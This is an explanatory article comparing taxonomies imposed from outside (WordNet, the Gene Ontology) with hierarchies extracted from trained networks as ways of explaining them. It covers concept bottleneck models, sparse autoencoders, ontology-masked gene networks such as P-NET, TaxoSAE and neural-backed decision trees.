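# Imposed Taxonomies and Learned Hierarchies in Interpretable Neural Networks

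## What a reference hierarchy is and how a network comes to have one

A reference hierarchy is a general-to-specific arrangement of concepts that people use to explain and check a neural network. They need one because the network's internal workings are unlabeled. A network passes an input, such as a photograph, through layers of simple units. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, which depends on the input and on weights learned in training. Someone who asks why the network classified a photograph as "bird" finds thousands of activations and millions of weights. To explain the result, that person needs concepts ("wing", "animal", "sky") and an account of which concepts fall under which. An imposed hierarchy takes this account from an outside source, such as a dictionary or a scientific database. Researchers can also extract a learned hierarchy from the trained network, and it does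 not always match the imposed one.

### Concepts, taxonomies and ontologies

A concept is a property or category, such as "bird" or "striped", that an input can have and a model can represent. An ontology is a written description of the concepts of a domain and the relations between them. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives the example of a university ontology with the concepts person, researcher and professor, and relations such as "supervised by". Under its rules, every researcher is a person with a PhD, and every professor is a researcher with tenure. The is-a links, from professor up to researcher and from researcher up to person, form the taxonomy. "Supervised by" is not part of the taxonomy, because having a professor as supervisor does not make someone a kind of professor.

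*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) defines an is-a link as an implication, in which P is a parent of C if C(v) ⇒ P(v) for every v. Every cat is an animal, for example, so "animal" is a parent of "cat". Researchers who look for hierarchies inside networks often use a looser rule. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because a racket in a picture typically implies tennis in the picture, even though a racket is not a kind of sport. A hierarchy that follows this looser rule can record a real regularity and still contain links that a taxonomist would reject.

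The simplest hierarchy is a tree, in which every child has exactly one parent. A directed acyclic graph is more general. Its links run from parent to child, a child may have several parents, and no chain of links leads back to its start. WordNet and the Gene Ontology, the two human-made hierarchies that matter most here, are both directed acyclic graphs.

### WordNet and the Gene Ontology

WordNet is a database of English that a group at Princeton University began in 1985. Its design follows theories of how people store words in memory. It groups words with the same meaning into synonym sets, or synsets, one for each concept, so "board" appears once with "plank" and once with "committee". According to *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), an is-a link between synsets requires that native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". They accept,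 for example, that a maple is a kind of tree and that a tree is a kind of plant. The test does not involve how things look. Only nouns have deep hierarchies. Adjectives are arranged differently, so "striped" has no parent. Princeton has stopped developing WordNet, but a community successor, Open English Wordnet, still publishes yearly editions, the latest on 31 December 2025.

Miller and colleagues expected most nouns in WordNet to have one parent, and they do. Among 82,115 nouns, *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) counts only 2,213 entries with more than one. But everything below such an entry inherits its multiple routes to the root, so about a quarter of the nouns have two or more routes (one has twelve). Turning WordNet into a tree therefore requires discarding links. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) keeps the parent that lies deepest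 below the root for each entry and breaks ties alphabetically. "The WordNet tree" in a given experiment thus depends on the rule used to discard links. American Scientist's *The Web of Words* argues more broadly that no single fixed hierarchy can capture the whole vocabulary, and that even the words for close relatives can be arranged in more than one way.

The Gene Ontology organizes terms that describe genes, roughly as WordNet organizes nouns. The terms cover the molecular function of a gene's product, the part of the cell where it works, and the larger biological process it serves. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, count 39,906 terms. Some terms are joined by is-a links, such as the one from "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" to "transcription regulator activity". Others are joined by part-of links, which divide a process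 into steps or a cell structure into components. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* describes the ontology as similar to a hierarchy, except that a term may have several parents.

The Gene Ontology has a different kind of authority from WordNet's. According to *The Gene Ontology Resource*, a small team of biologists and specialists in knowledge representation builds the structure from the scientific literature and in consultation with experts on each topic. Separate annotations link genes to terms, and more than 1.1 million of these are based on published experiments. The editors also keep revising the ontology. Between the releases of November 2022 and July 2025 they added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173, about a tenth of the total, and Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the release they worked with. A network built on the 2022 release contains units for terms that the editors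 have since withdrawn.

### Bird, cat and plane

The activations of one layer form a list of n numbers, which is a point in an n-dimensional space called the activation space. Schwalbe and colleagues make the standard assumption in this research that a single point can represent a concept. For example, the average of the points that many cat photographs produce can represent "cat". This is an approximation, since the photographs produce a cloud of points. To compare two concepts, researchers usually compare the directions of their vectors and ignore the lengths. Cosine similarity, which measures this, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

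Agglomerative clustering builds a tree from one vector per class. It joins the two most similar classes under a parent, whose vector is the average of theirs, and repeats until a single root remains.

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) uses three classes to show how such a tree can depart from WordNet. Simplified, WordNet's tree splits the root, "object", into "animal", which contains bird and cat, and "vehicle", which contains plane. An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes, may instead group bird with plane, because both appear against sky, and put cat on a separate branch.

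A two-dimensional example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose one dimension of the activation space represents sky and the other represents animal features such as eyes and legs, with plane at (1, 0), cat at (0, 1) and bird at (0.8, 0.6). Bird has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with plane and 0.6 with cat, so clustering joins it to plane. If bird were at (0.6, 0.8), clustering would join it to cat instead. A classifier could tell the three classes apart equally well in either case, so accuracy alone does not show which tree it has.

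Trained networks differ in whether they group animals apart from vehicles. Wan and colleagues clustered the classes of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network with 97.62% accuracy grouped all the animals together, apart from the vehicles, much as WordNet would. The one with 93.64% accuracy grouped airplane with cat and frog. Schwalbe and colleagues extracted a tree from the image side of SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, and it places bird next to deer. A network can therefore place bird beside plane, but this is not a general finding about classifiers. Classifiers can still rely on background, though. When Wan and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network photographs of seashores, a class absent from its training, it placed 88% of them among vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly as ships, although the photographs contained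 no ships.

### Concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders

In a concept bottleneck model the concepts come first. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give it the form

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where g turns the input x into predictions of k named concepts, and f computes the answer ŷ from those k numbers alone. In their model for knee X-rays, the concepts are ten findings that radiologists had graded on each training image, among them bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. The training loss, the quantity that training drives down, counts errors on the concepts as well as errors on the answer. Since nothing reaches f except through the concepts, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one number and watch the grade change. The ten findings form a plain list, however.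 No concept lies under another, so a bottleneck of this basic kind supplies names and leaves the hierarchy to somebody else.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a finished network and has no list of concepts. It takes the activations x of one layer, converts them into a longer vector f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that. In the notation of *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), training minimises

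$$\|x - (W_d f + b_d)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e).$$

Here W and b are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalizes heavy use of features. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats these columns as a dictionary from which the SAE picks a few entries for each input. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes both this version and a common variant that drops the λ term and keeps only the k highest-scoring features. The SAE's features are numbered, but they have no names or links between them. A person or a language model has to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. To find links,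 one can check how often features are active together. If "animal" is active nearly every time "cat" is, but "cat" is active only some of the time that "animal" is, then "animal" is a candidate parent of "cat".

### Fixing names and fixing links

The word "hierarchy" covers both the names of the concepts and the links between them. The two methods show that a researcher can fix either one while learning the other.

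| | Links fixed in advance | Links learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Names from a human vocabulary** | A network wired after the Gene Ontology | A tree clustered from a classifier's weights, with WordNet names on its nodes |
| **Names found by inspection** | An SAE with a parent-and-child structure built into its training | An SAE whose links come from features that fire together |

Concept names can come from several sources. Koh and colleagues took theirs from radiologists and birdwatchers. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes an earlier system in which the language model GPT-3 writes the concept descriptions for each class, so people don't have to do the labelling. The method in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) first discovers concepts inside a network, and a person then names each one after looking at the images that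 activate it most. According to the paper, this does not scale to large numbers of concepts.

A learned hierarchy may correctly show which classes a network groups together but mislead the reader when it names those groups from WordNet. Wan and colleagues name each parent after the nearest WordNet ancestor that its children share, which gives "mammal" for dog and cat. For bird and plane, the same rule gives something about as broad as "physical object", because WordNet has no entry for things that appear against sky. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving the example of fish and boat, which have water in common. Schwalbe and colleagues instead choose the WordNet entry whose vector is closest to the parent's. For the parent of bird and deer, that entry was "avifaunal", which does not describe a deer.

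Naming a unit in advance does not guarantee that it responds to what the name describes. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of the input drove the named units of concept bottleneck models, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A unit labelled "wing colour" can predict wing colour well from something other than the wing.

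### Wiring, training loss and yardstick

A hierarchy from any source can be introduced at different stages of a network's development. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of methods that combine prior knowledge with data, lists places where that knowledge can enter, including the architecture, the training loss and a check on the finished model.

When a hierarchy is used as wiring, it determines which units exist and which ones connect. A visible neural network has units that stand for genes and pathways, and it connects them only where the published ontology has links. Two genes can interact only at a term above both of them. This use constrains the network the most, because training cannot add a connection that the ontology lacks.

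A hierarchy can be added to the loss as a penalty. The survey's general formula adds a weighted penalty for violating prior knowledge to the ordinary loss. If that knowledge is a taxonomy, the penalty can be larger for mistaking a cat for a plane than for mistaking it for a bird. The network can still group birds with planes if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. The loss can also use a hierarchy derived from a network's own weights instead of a human one, as in the neural-backed decision trees of Wan and colleagues.

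Using a reference hierarchy to evaluate a network does not change the network. Schwalbe and colleagues extract a tree from a trained model and score its agreement with published ontologies. A low score shows that the model and the ontology differ, but not which of them suits the task better.

These uses also serve different ends. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) remarks that the survey's scheme treats interpretability as a side effect. An engineer may build a taxonomy into the architecture or the loss only to reduce the data needed or raise accuracy, so its presence does not by itself show that the model can be explained in terms of that taxonomy.

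### Plausibility, faithfulness and auditability

Plausibility is the degree to which a hierarchy agrees with a human ontology. Schwalbe and colleagues call a tree plausible when it is a slice of the ontology, so a tree can be plausible under one ontology but not another. Faithfulness is the degree to which a hierarchy describes what the model actually does. To measure it, the researchers have the model classify by walking down the tree from the root, then divide its accuracy by its accuracy without the tree. This ratio is a rough proxy, since the two procedures could be right equally often but wrong on different pictures.

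A hierarchy can be a plausible description of a classifier without being a faithful one. If a classifier treats birds as things in the sky, WordNet's tree, which groups bird with cat under animal, is plausible but unfaithful, while a tree that groups bird with plane is faithful but implausible. A reader who sees only WordNet's tree has no reason to doubt it, and will be surprised when the classifier mistakes a bird on a lawn for a cat.

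A model is auditable if someone other than its builder can check, in stated terms, what it relies on. Confalonieri and Guizzardi argue that ontologies help because they are shared models, open to people who had no part in building the system. Koh and colleagues check named concepts by measuring how accurately the model predicts each one on unseen data. A learned hierarchy can also pass an audit, once someone states what its nodes mean. Wan and colleagues proposed that the root of one tree separated animals from vehicles. They tested this with pictures of animals and vehicles from classes that were not in the training data, and between 80% and 95% of the pictures went down the predicted branch.

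An auditable hierarchy may still be wrong about the model. Suppose a classifier identifies birds by the sky behind them. WordNet's tree, used to describe this classifier, implies that it relies on the animal, and an outsider can show that this is false by testing it on photographs of birds on lawns. Conversely, a hierarchy may describe the model exactly without being auditable. It might make feature 4,117 the parent of features 212 and 9,030 when nobody has worked out what any of them respond to. An outsider could confirm that the features fire together as the links predict, but still couldn't tell whether the model relies on the animal or the sky.

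## The case for imposing a published taxonomy

Curators define the terms of an imposed hierarchy such as the Gene Ontology independently of any network that researchers explain with it, so outsiders can check those explanations. Suppose a hospital is told that a model rated a tumour as dangerous largely because of its "DNA repair" unit. A biologist who had no part in building the model can look up DNA repair, find the genes annotated to it, and test whether the unit responds when those genes carry mutations. If the unit fails the test, the builder can't rescue the claim by redefining DNA repair. By contrast, someone wrote the label on an SAE feature after looking at the inputs that activate it, and could have widened or narrowed the label until it fitted.

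A published taxonomy also gives different laboratories the same units to talk about. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers on visible neural networks and describes the public databases behind these networks as the product of decades of biomedical research. But the review finds no standard terminology, software or benchmarks, so two groups can start from the same database and still build networks that are hard to compare.

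*Deep GONet* (Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2021) adds a medical argument for bringing in an ontology before training. Researchers usually explain a network after training it, by identifying which inputs mattered most. When the inputs are measurements of gene activity, this produces a list of genes, and a physician still needs an ontology to know which biological functions those genes serve. Two methods of explaining the same prediction after training may also pick out different causes.

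The last argument is statistical. A tumour study may have a few hundred patients and tens of thousands of measurements for each, so a flexible network will fit the noise. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, present prior knowledge as a way to shrink the set of models that training has to search. This helps only if curators have already recorded most of what matters. According to *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, the designers of Knowledge-Primed Neural Networks assumed that most of the regulatory relationships they needed were already known from other contexts.

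### Wiring a network after an ontology

For example, a network might predict from a tumour's mutations whether the cancer has spread. Its first layer has one unit per gene. The next layer has one unit for each of the most specific terms, and a gene feeds a term only if the database lists that gene under it. Each term then feeds its parent terms, and so on up to a final unit that gives the prediction.

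An ordinary layer computes its activations from those of the layer below with a full matrix of weights W. A visible network multiplies that matrix, entry by entry, by a mask M of zeros and ones:

$$a^{[l+1]} = \sigma\big((M^{[l]} \odot W^{[l]})\,a^{[l]} + b^{[l]}\big), \qquad M^{[l]}_{ji} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if term } i \text{ is a child of term } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here a holds a layer's activations, b holds the offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. Under the rule given by Thapa and colleagues, the weight from term i to term j is learnable if i is a child of j, and otherwise stays at 0. A weight between a gene and a term is learnable only if the gene belongs to that term. Training can still weaken a permitted link, even reducing its weight to 0.

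The formula needs terms arranged in layers, but the Gene Ontology is a directed acyclic graph, so a term may lie at several distances from the root. Bourgeais and colleagues place each term by its longest path from the root, which spreads 11,991 biological-process terms over 19 levels. The ontology's curators fixed the terms and links, but the network's builders chose how much of the ontology to use. They used six levels, from level 7 up to level 2, because that choice performed best.

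*Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* (Allemailem, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes PathKAN, a network that estimates the risk of colorectal cancer progressing. It has 9,749 genes as inputs and 1,792 pathways in the next layer. A dense layer of that size would have 17,470,208 connections, and the mask keeps 76,925 of them, or 0.44%. The median pathway takes input from 25 genes, and the median gene feeds four pathways. The training data came from 596 patients, so the mask reduces the layer from about 29,000 connections per patient to about 129.

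PathKAN's second masked layer connects pathways to other pathways using links that Allemailem and colleagues derived from a database of physical protein interactions, rather than is-a links. Used directly, the interactions would have joined about 94% of all pathway pairs and barely constrained the layer, so the team kept only each pathway's fifteen strongest partners. Claims about this layer therefore depend partly on a cut-off that the builders chose, which an outsider can't look up in a published ontology.

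### DCell and P-NET

The design goes back to DCell, which Ma, Yu and colleagues described in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (*Nature Methods*, April 2018). DCell predicts how well a cell grows from its genotype, meaning which of its genes are altered. In the abstract *Developing the D-Cell*, Ideker, one of the designers, writes that the hierarchy contains 2,526 subsystems of a cell and that the model was trained on several million genotypes. He reports that the simulated growth is nearly as accurate as laboratory observation. Each subsystem has a group of neurons instead of one, since a cell component may do several jobs. The groups range from 20 to 1,075 neurons, according to *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a set of notes that quotes the paper. Ma and colleagues found that 484 subsystems, about a fifth of the total, account for 80% of the importance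 for predicting growth, so a biologist inspecting the model can start with a fairly short list.

Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) applied the design to patient data in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*. Their network, P-NET, connects genes to 3,007 curated pathways, and the pathways to one another along known child–parent links. They trained and tested it on 1,013 prostate cancers, of which 333 were resistant to hormone treatment and 680 were primary tumours. On held-out cases its area under the ROC curve was 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of ranking a random resistant case above a random primary one, compared with 50% for guessing. P-NET also outperformed a dense network with the same number of parameters, and the difference was statistically significant for training sets of up to 500 samples. That fits the statistical argument, which predicts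 the largest benefit where data are scarce, but it takes a comparison with randomised wiring to tell whether the biology or just the sparseness helped.

The next analysis by Elmarakeby and colleagues is probably the best example of why named units are useful. They scored every gene and pathway by its contribution to the prediction. Known drivers of prostate cancer scored near the top, as did MDM4, a gene whose role in treatment resistance was poorly understood. Several layers pointed to pathways around TP53, a tumour-suppressor gene that MDM4 can inhibit. The researchers therefore tested MDM4 in the laboratory. Disabling it slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells, and a drug that blocks it worked better on cells with intact TP53 than on cells with mutated TP53.

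A dense network could also have flagged MDM4, since the inputs of any network on these data are named genes. The taxonomy's pathway layers connected MDM4 to TP53, which gave a reason to compare cells with and without a working copy of TP53. The laboratory result confirms that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, but not that the units named after TP53 pathways compute what their names describe.

A more direct test is to give the network a task whose biology is already well established. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a new version of P-NET to predict which cancer cell lines carry a TP53 mutation. The top gene was MDM2, a well-known regulator of TP53, and the top pathway in the first pathway layer was a response to DNA damage that depends on TP53's protein. The third pathway in that layer was the trafficking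 of AMPA receptors, which are found on nerve cells. Its connection to TP53, if there is one, isn't obvious. An outsider can at least see that this result looks odd, because the unit has a name with a public definition.

Thapa and colleagues warn against reading too much into such names and recommend treating high-scoring terms as suggestions. Training adjusts weights to improve predictions, regardless of what the units are called. Most genes belong to many terms, so a useful signal from one gene can reach the output by several routes, and chance may determine which one it takes. PathKAN illustrates the danger. It was designed so that people could read the small learned curve on each connection, which shows how a gene's activity affects a pathway. When Allemailem and colleagues refitted the network on resampled patients, three of the six curves they examined typically reversed direction. A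 gene's overall effect on the final risk was far more stable.

PathKAN put pairs of patients in the right order of risk about 60% of the time, compared with about 62% for a random forest (a standard method with no pathways in it) and 70% for a simple model using stage, age, sex and tumour site. Accuracy therefore doesn't justify the mask in this study. The case for it has to rest on what it lets people inspect, and inspecting single connections did not give reliable results.

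Some builders soften the mask. In Deep GONet every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and the loss contains a penalty on connections that the ontology lacks:

$$L_{GO} = \sum_{l} \big\| W^{(l)} \otimes (1 - C^{(l)}) \big\|_2^2.$$

C has a 1 wherever the Gene Ontology has a link, so the penalty falls only on the other weights; ⊗ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. An α near 0 gives an ordinary network, with no basis for calling it interpretable, and a very large α effectively imposes a hard mask. Bourgeais and colleagues used a penalty instead of a hard mask because a third of the measurements on their gene chip had no annotation, and a hard mask would have discarded them.

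### TaxoSAE: a taxonomy inside a sparse autoencoder

Visible neural networks need their taxonomy from the start, so they can't be used to explain an already-trained language model. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) puts the taxonomy into the SAE instead. An ordinary SAE has no links between its features, so the "cow" feature can fire when the "mammal" feature doesn't. Researchers call it feature absorption when a specific feature fires in place of a more general one. TaxoSAE trains the general feature to fire as well.

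The system consists of a stack of SAEs, one for each level of the taxonomy. The first reconstructs the language model's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a question. The second takes that reconstruction as its input, and the third takes the second's reconstruction. Each SAE has about 10,000 free features and a small number of slots, which are features the designers assigned to named concepts in advance. In the animal version, the first SAE has slots for 18 animals, the second for six classes such as mammal and bird, and the third for vertebrate and invertebrate. Other slots represent the property the question is about, such as lifespan.

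The training questions carry a label only for the most specific concept. For "How many years does a cow typically live?" the label is "cow", and the first SAE learns to activate the cow slot. The second SAE has no label, so the method works out a target from the first:

$$p^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{(k)}_{\text{taxo}}\big), \qquad \tilde{u}^{(k+1)} = \arg\max_j \big[A^{(k)} p^{(k)}\big]_j.$$

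The softmax turns the slot activations z at level k into probabilities p. The matrix A contains the published is-a links, with a 1 where concept j is the parent of a concept at level k. Multiplying A by p gives each parent the sum of its children's probabilities, and the parent with the largest sum becomes the target at the next level. The loss trains the next SAE to make that parent's slot the most active.

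Suppose the first SAE gives cow 0.70, antelope 0.10, bat 0.05, eagle 0.10 and frog 0.05. Summing these by class gives mammal 0.85, bird 0.10 and amphibian 0.05, so the second SAE's target is mammal. The sum matters when the first SAE is unsure. If it gives eagle 0.35, cow 0.25, antelope 0.20, bat 0.15 and frog 0.05, eagle has the highest single score, but the target is still mammal, with 0.60 against 0.35 for bird. If the first SAE is confidently wrong, the second learns from a wrong target. Training therefore encourages the rule "if cow, then mammal" but does not guarantee that it holds on every input.

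Guo and colleagues ran three main tests, on the animals and on a second taxonomy of biographical facts, in which "birth city" falls under "place of birth", which falls under "life places". In the readout test, they asked the model about a concept and checked whether the right slot was the most active. In the swap test, they turned one slot off and another on, put the altered activations back into the language model, and checked its answer. After a swap from cow to eagle, for example, the question "What covers a cow's body?" should get the answer "feathers". The last test used animals and relations that were not in the SAEs' training data.

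The baselines are stacks of ordinary SAEs, without slots. The stronger ones match each concept to the feature whose average activation stands out most for it. One of them keeps TaxoSAE's first level and uses ordinary SAEs only above it.

| Test | Biographies: TaxoSAE | Biographies: best baseline | Animals: TaxoSAE | Animals: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level parent read from questions about a middle-level concept | 92.0% | 60.7% | 86.6% | 64.7% |
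| Swap of a most specific concept | 84.7% | 81.8% | 43.6% | 40.5% |
| Swap of a middle-level concept | 41.8% | 16.3% | 27.6% | 25.5% |
| Unseen concept placed under the right middle-level parent | 91.4% | 75.9% | 63.9% | 26.0% |

(For swaps of the most specific concepts, the table leaves out the baseline that shares TaxoSAE's first level, since its score is identical.)

The gains are large in reading parents and in placing unseen concepts. TaxoSAE assigned unseen animals to the correct one of six classes 63.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It was right on at least 99% of the questions for 12 of the 24 new animals, but did badly on others, including sparrow, owl and goldfish. The swap results are more mixed. The middle-level gain of 25.5 points comes from the biographies, and the gain among the animals is only about two points.

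TaxoSAE is better than ordinary SAEs at confining an edit to one concept. When Guo and colleagues switched off a concept's slot, the model's accuracy on questions about that concept fell to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on the other concepts stayed between 91% and 100%. Switching off the features selected from ordinary SAEs for a middle-level animal concept cut accuracy on the other concepts to 43%.

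A comparison by Guo and colleagues helps separate the effect of the hierarchy from the effect of having labels. They also trained a single flat SAE with labelled slots for all three levels of the biographies. It identified the concepts about as well as the stack did, but its swaps of the most specific concepts succeeded only 5.5% of the time, against 84.7% for the stack. Changing "birth city" to another relation left the flat SAE's higher slots on the old parents, so the edited activations contained a contradiction. In the stack, the edit passes upward, and the second SAE identified the new parent every time. The comparison shows that the levels need to change together. It leaves open whether this requires stacking, because the test changed the flat SAE's slots at only one level, and someone could use the taxonomy to change the parent slots by hand.

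The setting is also very favourable to an imposed taxonomy. Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and first fine-tuned it until it had learned every fact in the data. Those facts included the taxonomy itself, which the animal version covered with 1,126 questions, such as whether a cow is a mammal. The SAEs therefore recovered a hierarchy that the researchers had just trained into the model. Guo and colleagues repeated the readout and swap tests for the biographies on a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after the same fine-tuning. TaxoSAE again matched or beat every baseline, though swaps succeeded less often than on GPT-2 small (60.5% and 13.7% at the two levels). Both taxonomies have three levels and 18 most specific concepts, and no concept has two parents. WordNet and the Gene Ontology are thousands of times larger, and some of their concepts have two parents.

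### Carrying a correction through the hierarchy

The swap results lead to another argument for hierarchies. In the concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, a radiologist's correction changes only one concept, because the concepts form a plain list. A taxonomy specifies which other concepts must change too. If every dog is an animal, switching "dog" on requires switching "animal" on, and switching "animal" off requires switching "dog" off. Switching "dog" off or "animal" on requires no change to the other concept, because a picture can contain an animal that isn't a dog.

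*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) describes a bottleneck that carries edits down from parent to child, the opposite direction from TaxoSAE. It represents images and concepts as points in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the origin. The number of nodes in a tree grows similarly with depth, so a tree fits without crowding. General concepts lie near the origin and specific ones farther out. Each concept has a cone opening away from the origin, wide for "animal" and narrow for "dog", and a general concept's cone should contain the specific concepts below it.

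An image activates a concept when it falls inside the concept's cone:

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi(z, c_i)}{\omega(c_i)}\right).$$

Here φ is the angle of the image z from the axis of concept c_i's cone, ω is half the cone's width, and η sets how strict the test is. An image near the axis gives a high activation, and one far outside the cone gives zero. A concept's children are the concepts whose own points fall inside its cone, so if a user switches off "animal", the method also switches off every concept in the animal cone.

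Uyterlinde and colleagues tried this on misclassified images. They switched off a concept that had contributed to the error but was absent from the image, and they also switched off the concept's children. This corrected the prediction for 19% more images than in an ordinary bottleneck, where the same correction affects only one concept.

The result is weaker evidence for published taxonomies in particular than it looks, because the parent–child links come from the geometry of a model already trained on images and text. WordNet was used to calibrate the width of the cones, with 10,000 pairs of words. When Uyterlinde and colleagues added WordNet's own links to the ordinary bottleneck and passed corrections along them, they measured no benefit. WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 concepts used for one set of images, and none of the concepts that contributed most had a valid child in it, so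 corrections to those concepts had no WordNet links to follow. A language model had written the concepts as descriptions of what each class looks like, without tying them to WordNet's entries.

The geometry does not ensure that a parent concept is active whenever its child is. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured how often active children had active parents, using parent-child pairs confirmed in WordNet. On a set of scene photographs, the parent was active 84% of the time at the loosest setting and 17% at the strictest, compared with 63% and 8% for the ordinary bottleneck. When few concepts could be active, even the better model often activated "school" without "building".

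### Matching levels to layers

Anyone who imposes a hierarchy on a deep network also has to decide where in the network each level belongs. Visible neural networks put specific terms close to the input and general ones close to the output. This order suits gene data because pathways are made up of genes. Image classifiers may need the opposite order, because their early layers respond to textures and other features that many classes share, and only the later layers separate one class from another.

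*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It starts from a table of each class's attributes and pairs groups of classes with all the attributes each group shares. Dog, cat and tiger share "animal" and "vertebrate". Cat and tiger also share "feline", so their pair is more specific, with fewer classes and more attributes. Ordered by specificity, the pairs form a formal concept lattice, a hierarchy in which a node can have several parents. For one of the paper's data sets, the lattice has 26 levels. The hierarchy follows mechanically from the table, so a reader who disputes a link can trace it to particular entries.

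To choose a block of the network for each level of the lattice, they measure how finely each block already sorts the classes. They divide the block's activations into as many clusters as there are classes and calculate the average number of different classes per cluster. They then calculate the average number of classes per group at each level of the lattice, and assign the level to the earliest block whose clusters average no more classes than its groups do. If the clusters average six classes in the second block, four in the third and two in the fourth, a level whose groups average three classes is assigned to the fourth. Training then teaches that block to predict the level's attributes and narrow down the possible classes. For example, predicting whiskers and fur might narrow the classes to cat, dog, lion and tiger, and predicting "domesticated" in a later block would narrow them to cat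 and dog.

The table of attributes fixes which concepts exist and which are more general, as in any imposed hierarchy. The network's activations determine how deep in the network each level is placed, so the same lattice may be placed at different depths in another architecture.

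## The case for taking the hierarchy from the trained network

Vemuri and colleagues use the network's activations to decide where each level belongs, but the levels themselves come from a table written by people. Supporters of learned hierarchies would take the levels from the network as well. They argue that an explanation of a model should use the model's own distinctions, and that a human taxonomy records distinctions people drew for other purposes. WordNet's compilers wanted to know which sentences native speakers accept, and the Gene Ontology's editors want to summarise the biological literature.

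Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, explain an image model using concepts that an SAE discovers. They take the links between concepts from activations to avoid "mismatches between imposed taxonomies and the representations that the model actually uses". They raise the same objection to hierarchies that a language model writes, since those also come from outside the model being explained.

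Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions, and found a general "pool" feature with child features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The captions are the likely cause, because English uses "pool" for both the water and the game. A taxonomy with separate branches for furniture and bodies of water would be easier to read, but it would hide the word's likely influence on how CLIP represents images. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues extracted a tree from a classifier with 100 classes, the classes in some groups shared a cylindrical shape or a blue background.

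The argument depends on the network containing a hierarchy and on the extraction method not adding one of its own. The second condition is easy to violate. Agglomerative clustering, for instance, returns a tree for any set of vectors, including random ones.

### Neural-backed decision trees

Researchers were already building decision trees from neural networks' outputs in the 1990s. The neural-backed decision tree, which Wan and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes its structure from the network's weights instead. It replaces only the last layer of a classifier. That layer scores each class k by the inner product w_k · x, where w_k is the class's weight vector and x holds the activations of the previous layer, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Classes whose weight vectors point in similar directions get similar scores on most pictures, so the vectors can be used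 to identify which classes the last layer treats alike.

To build the tree, Wan and colleagues scale every weight vector to length 1 and cluster the results. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with plane at (1, 0), bird at (0.8, 0.6) and cat at (0, 1), and add dog at (−0.28, 0.96). Clustering then takes three steps:

| Step | Most similar pair | Cosine similarity | Vector of the new parent |
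|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat and dog | 0.96 | (−0.14, 0.98) |
| 2 | plane and bird | 0.80 | (0.90, 0.30) |
| 3 | the two parents | 0.18 | (0.38, 0.64) |

After the first step, bird could have joined the cat–dog group, but its similarity to that group's parent is only 0.48. Each parent's vector is the average of the vectors for all the classes below it, so the root's vector is the average of all four.

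The tree classifies a picture by giving each branch a probability and multiplying along each path:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,n_j \cdot x}}{\sum_{c \in C(i)} e^{\,n_c \cdot x}}, \qquad p(k) = \prod_{i \in P_k} p\big(C_k(i) \mid i\big).$$

Here n_j is the vector of node j, C(i) is the set of children of node i, P_k is the path from the root to class k, and C_k(i) is the node that follows i on that path.

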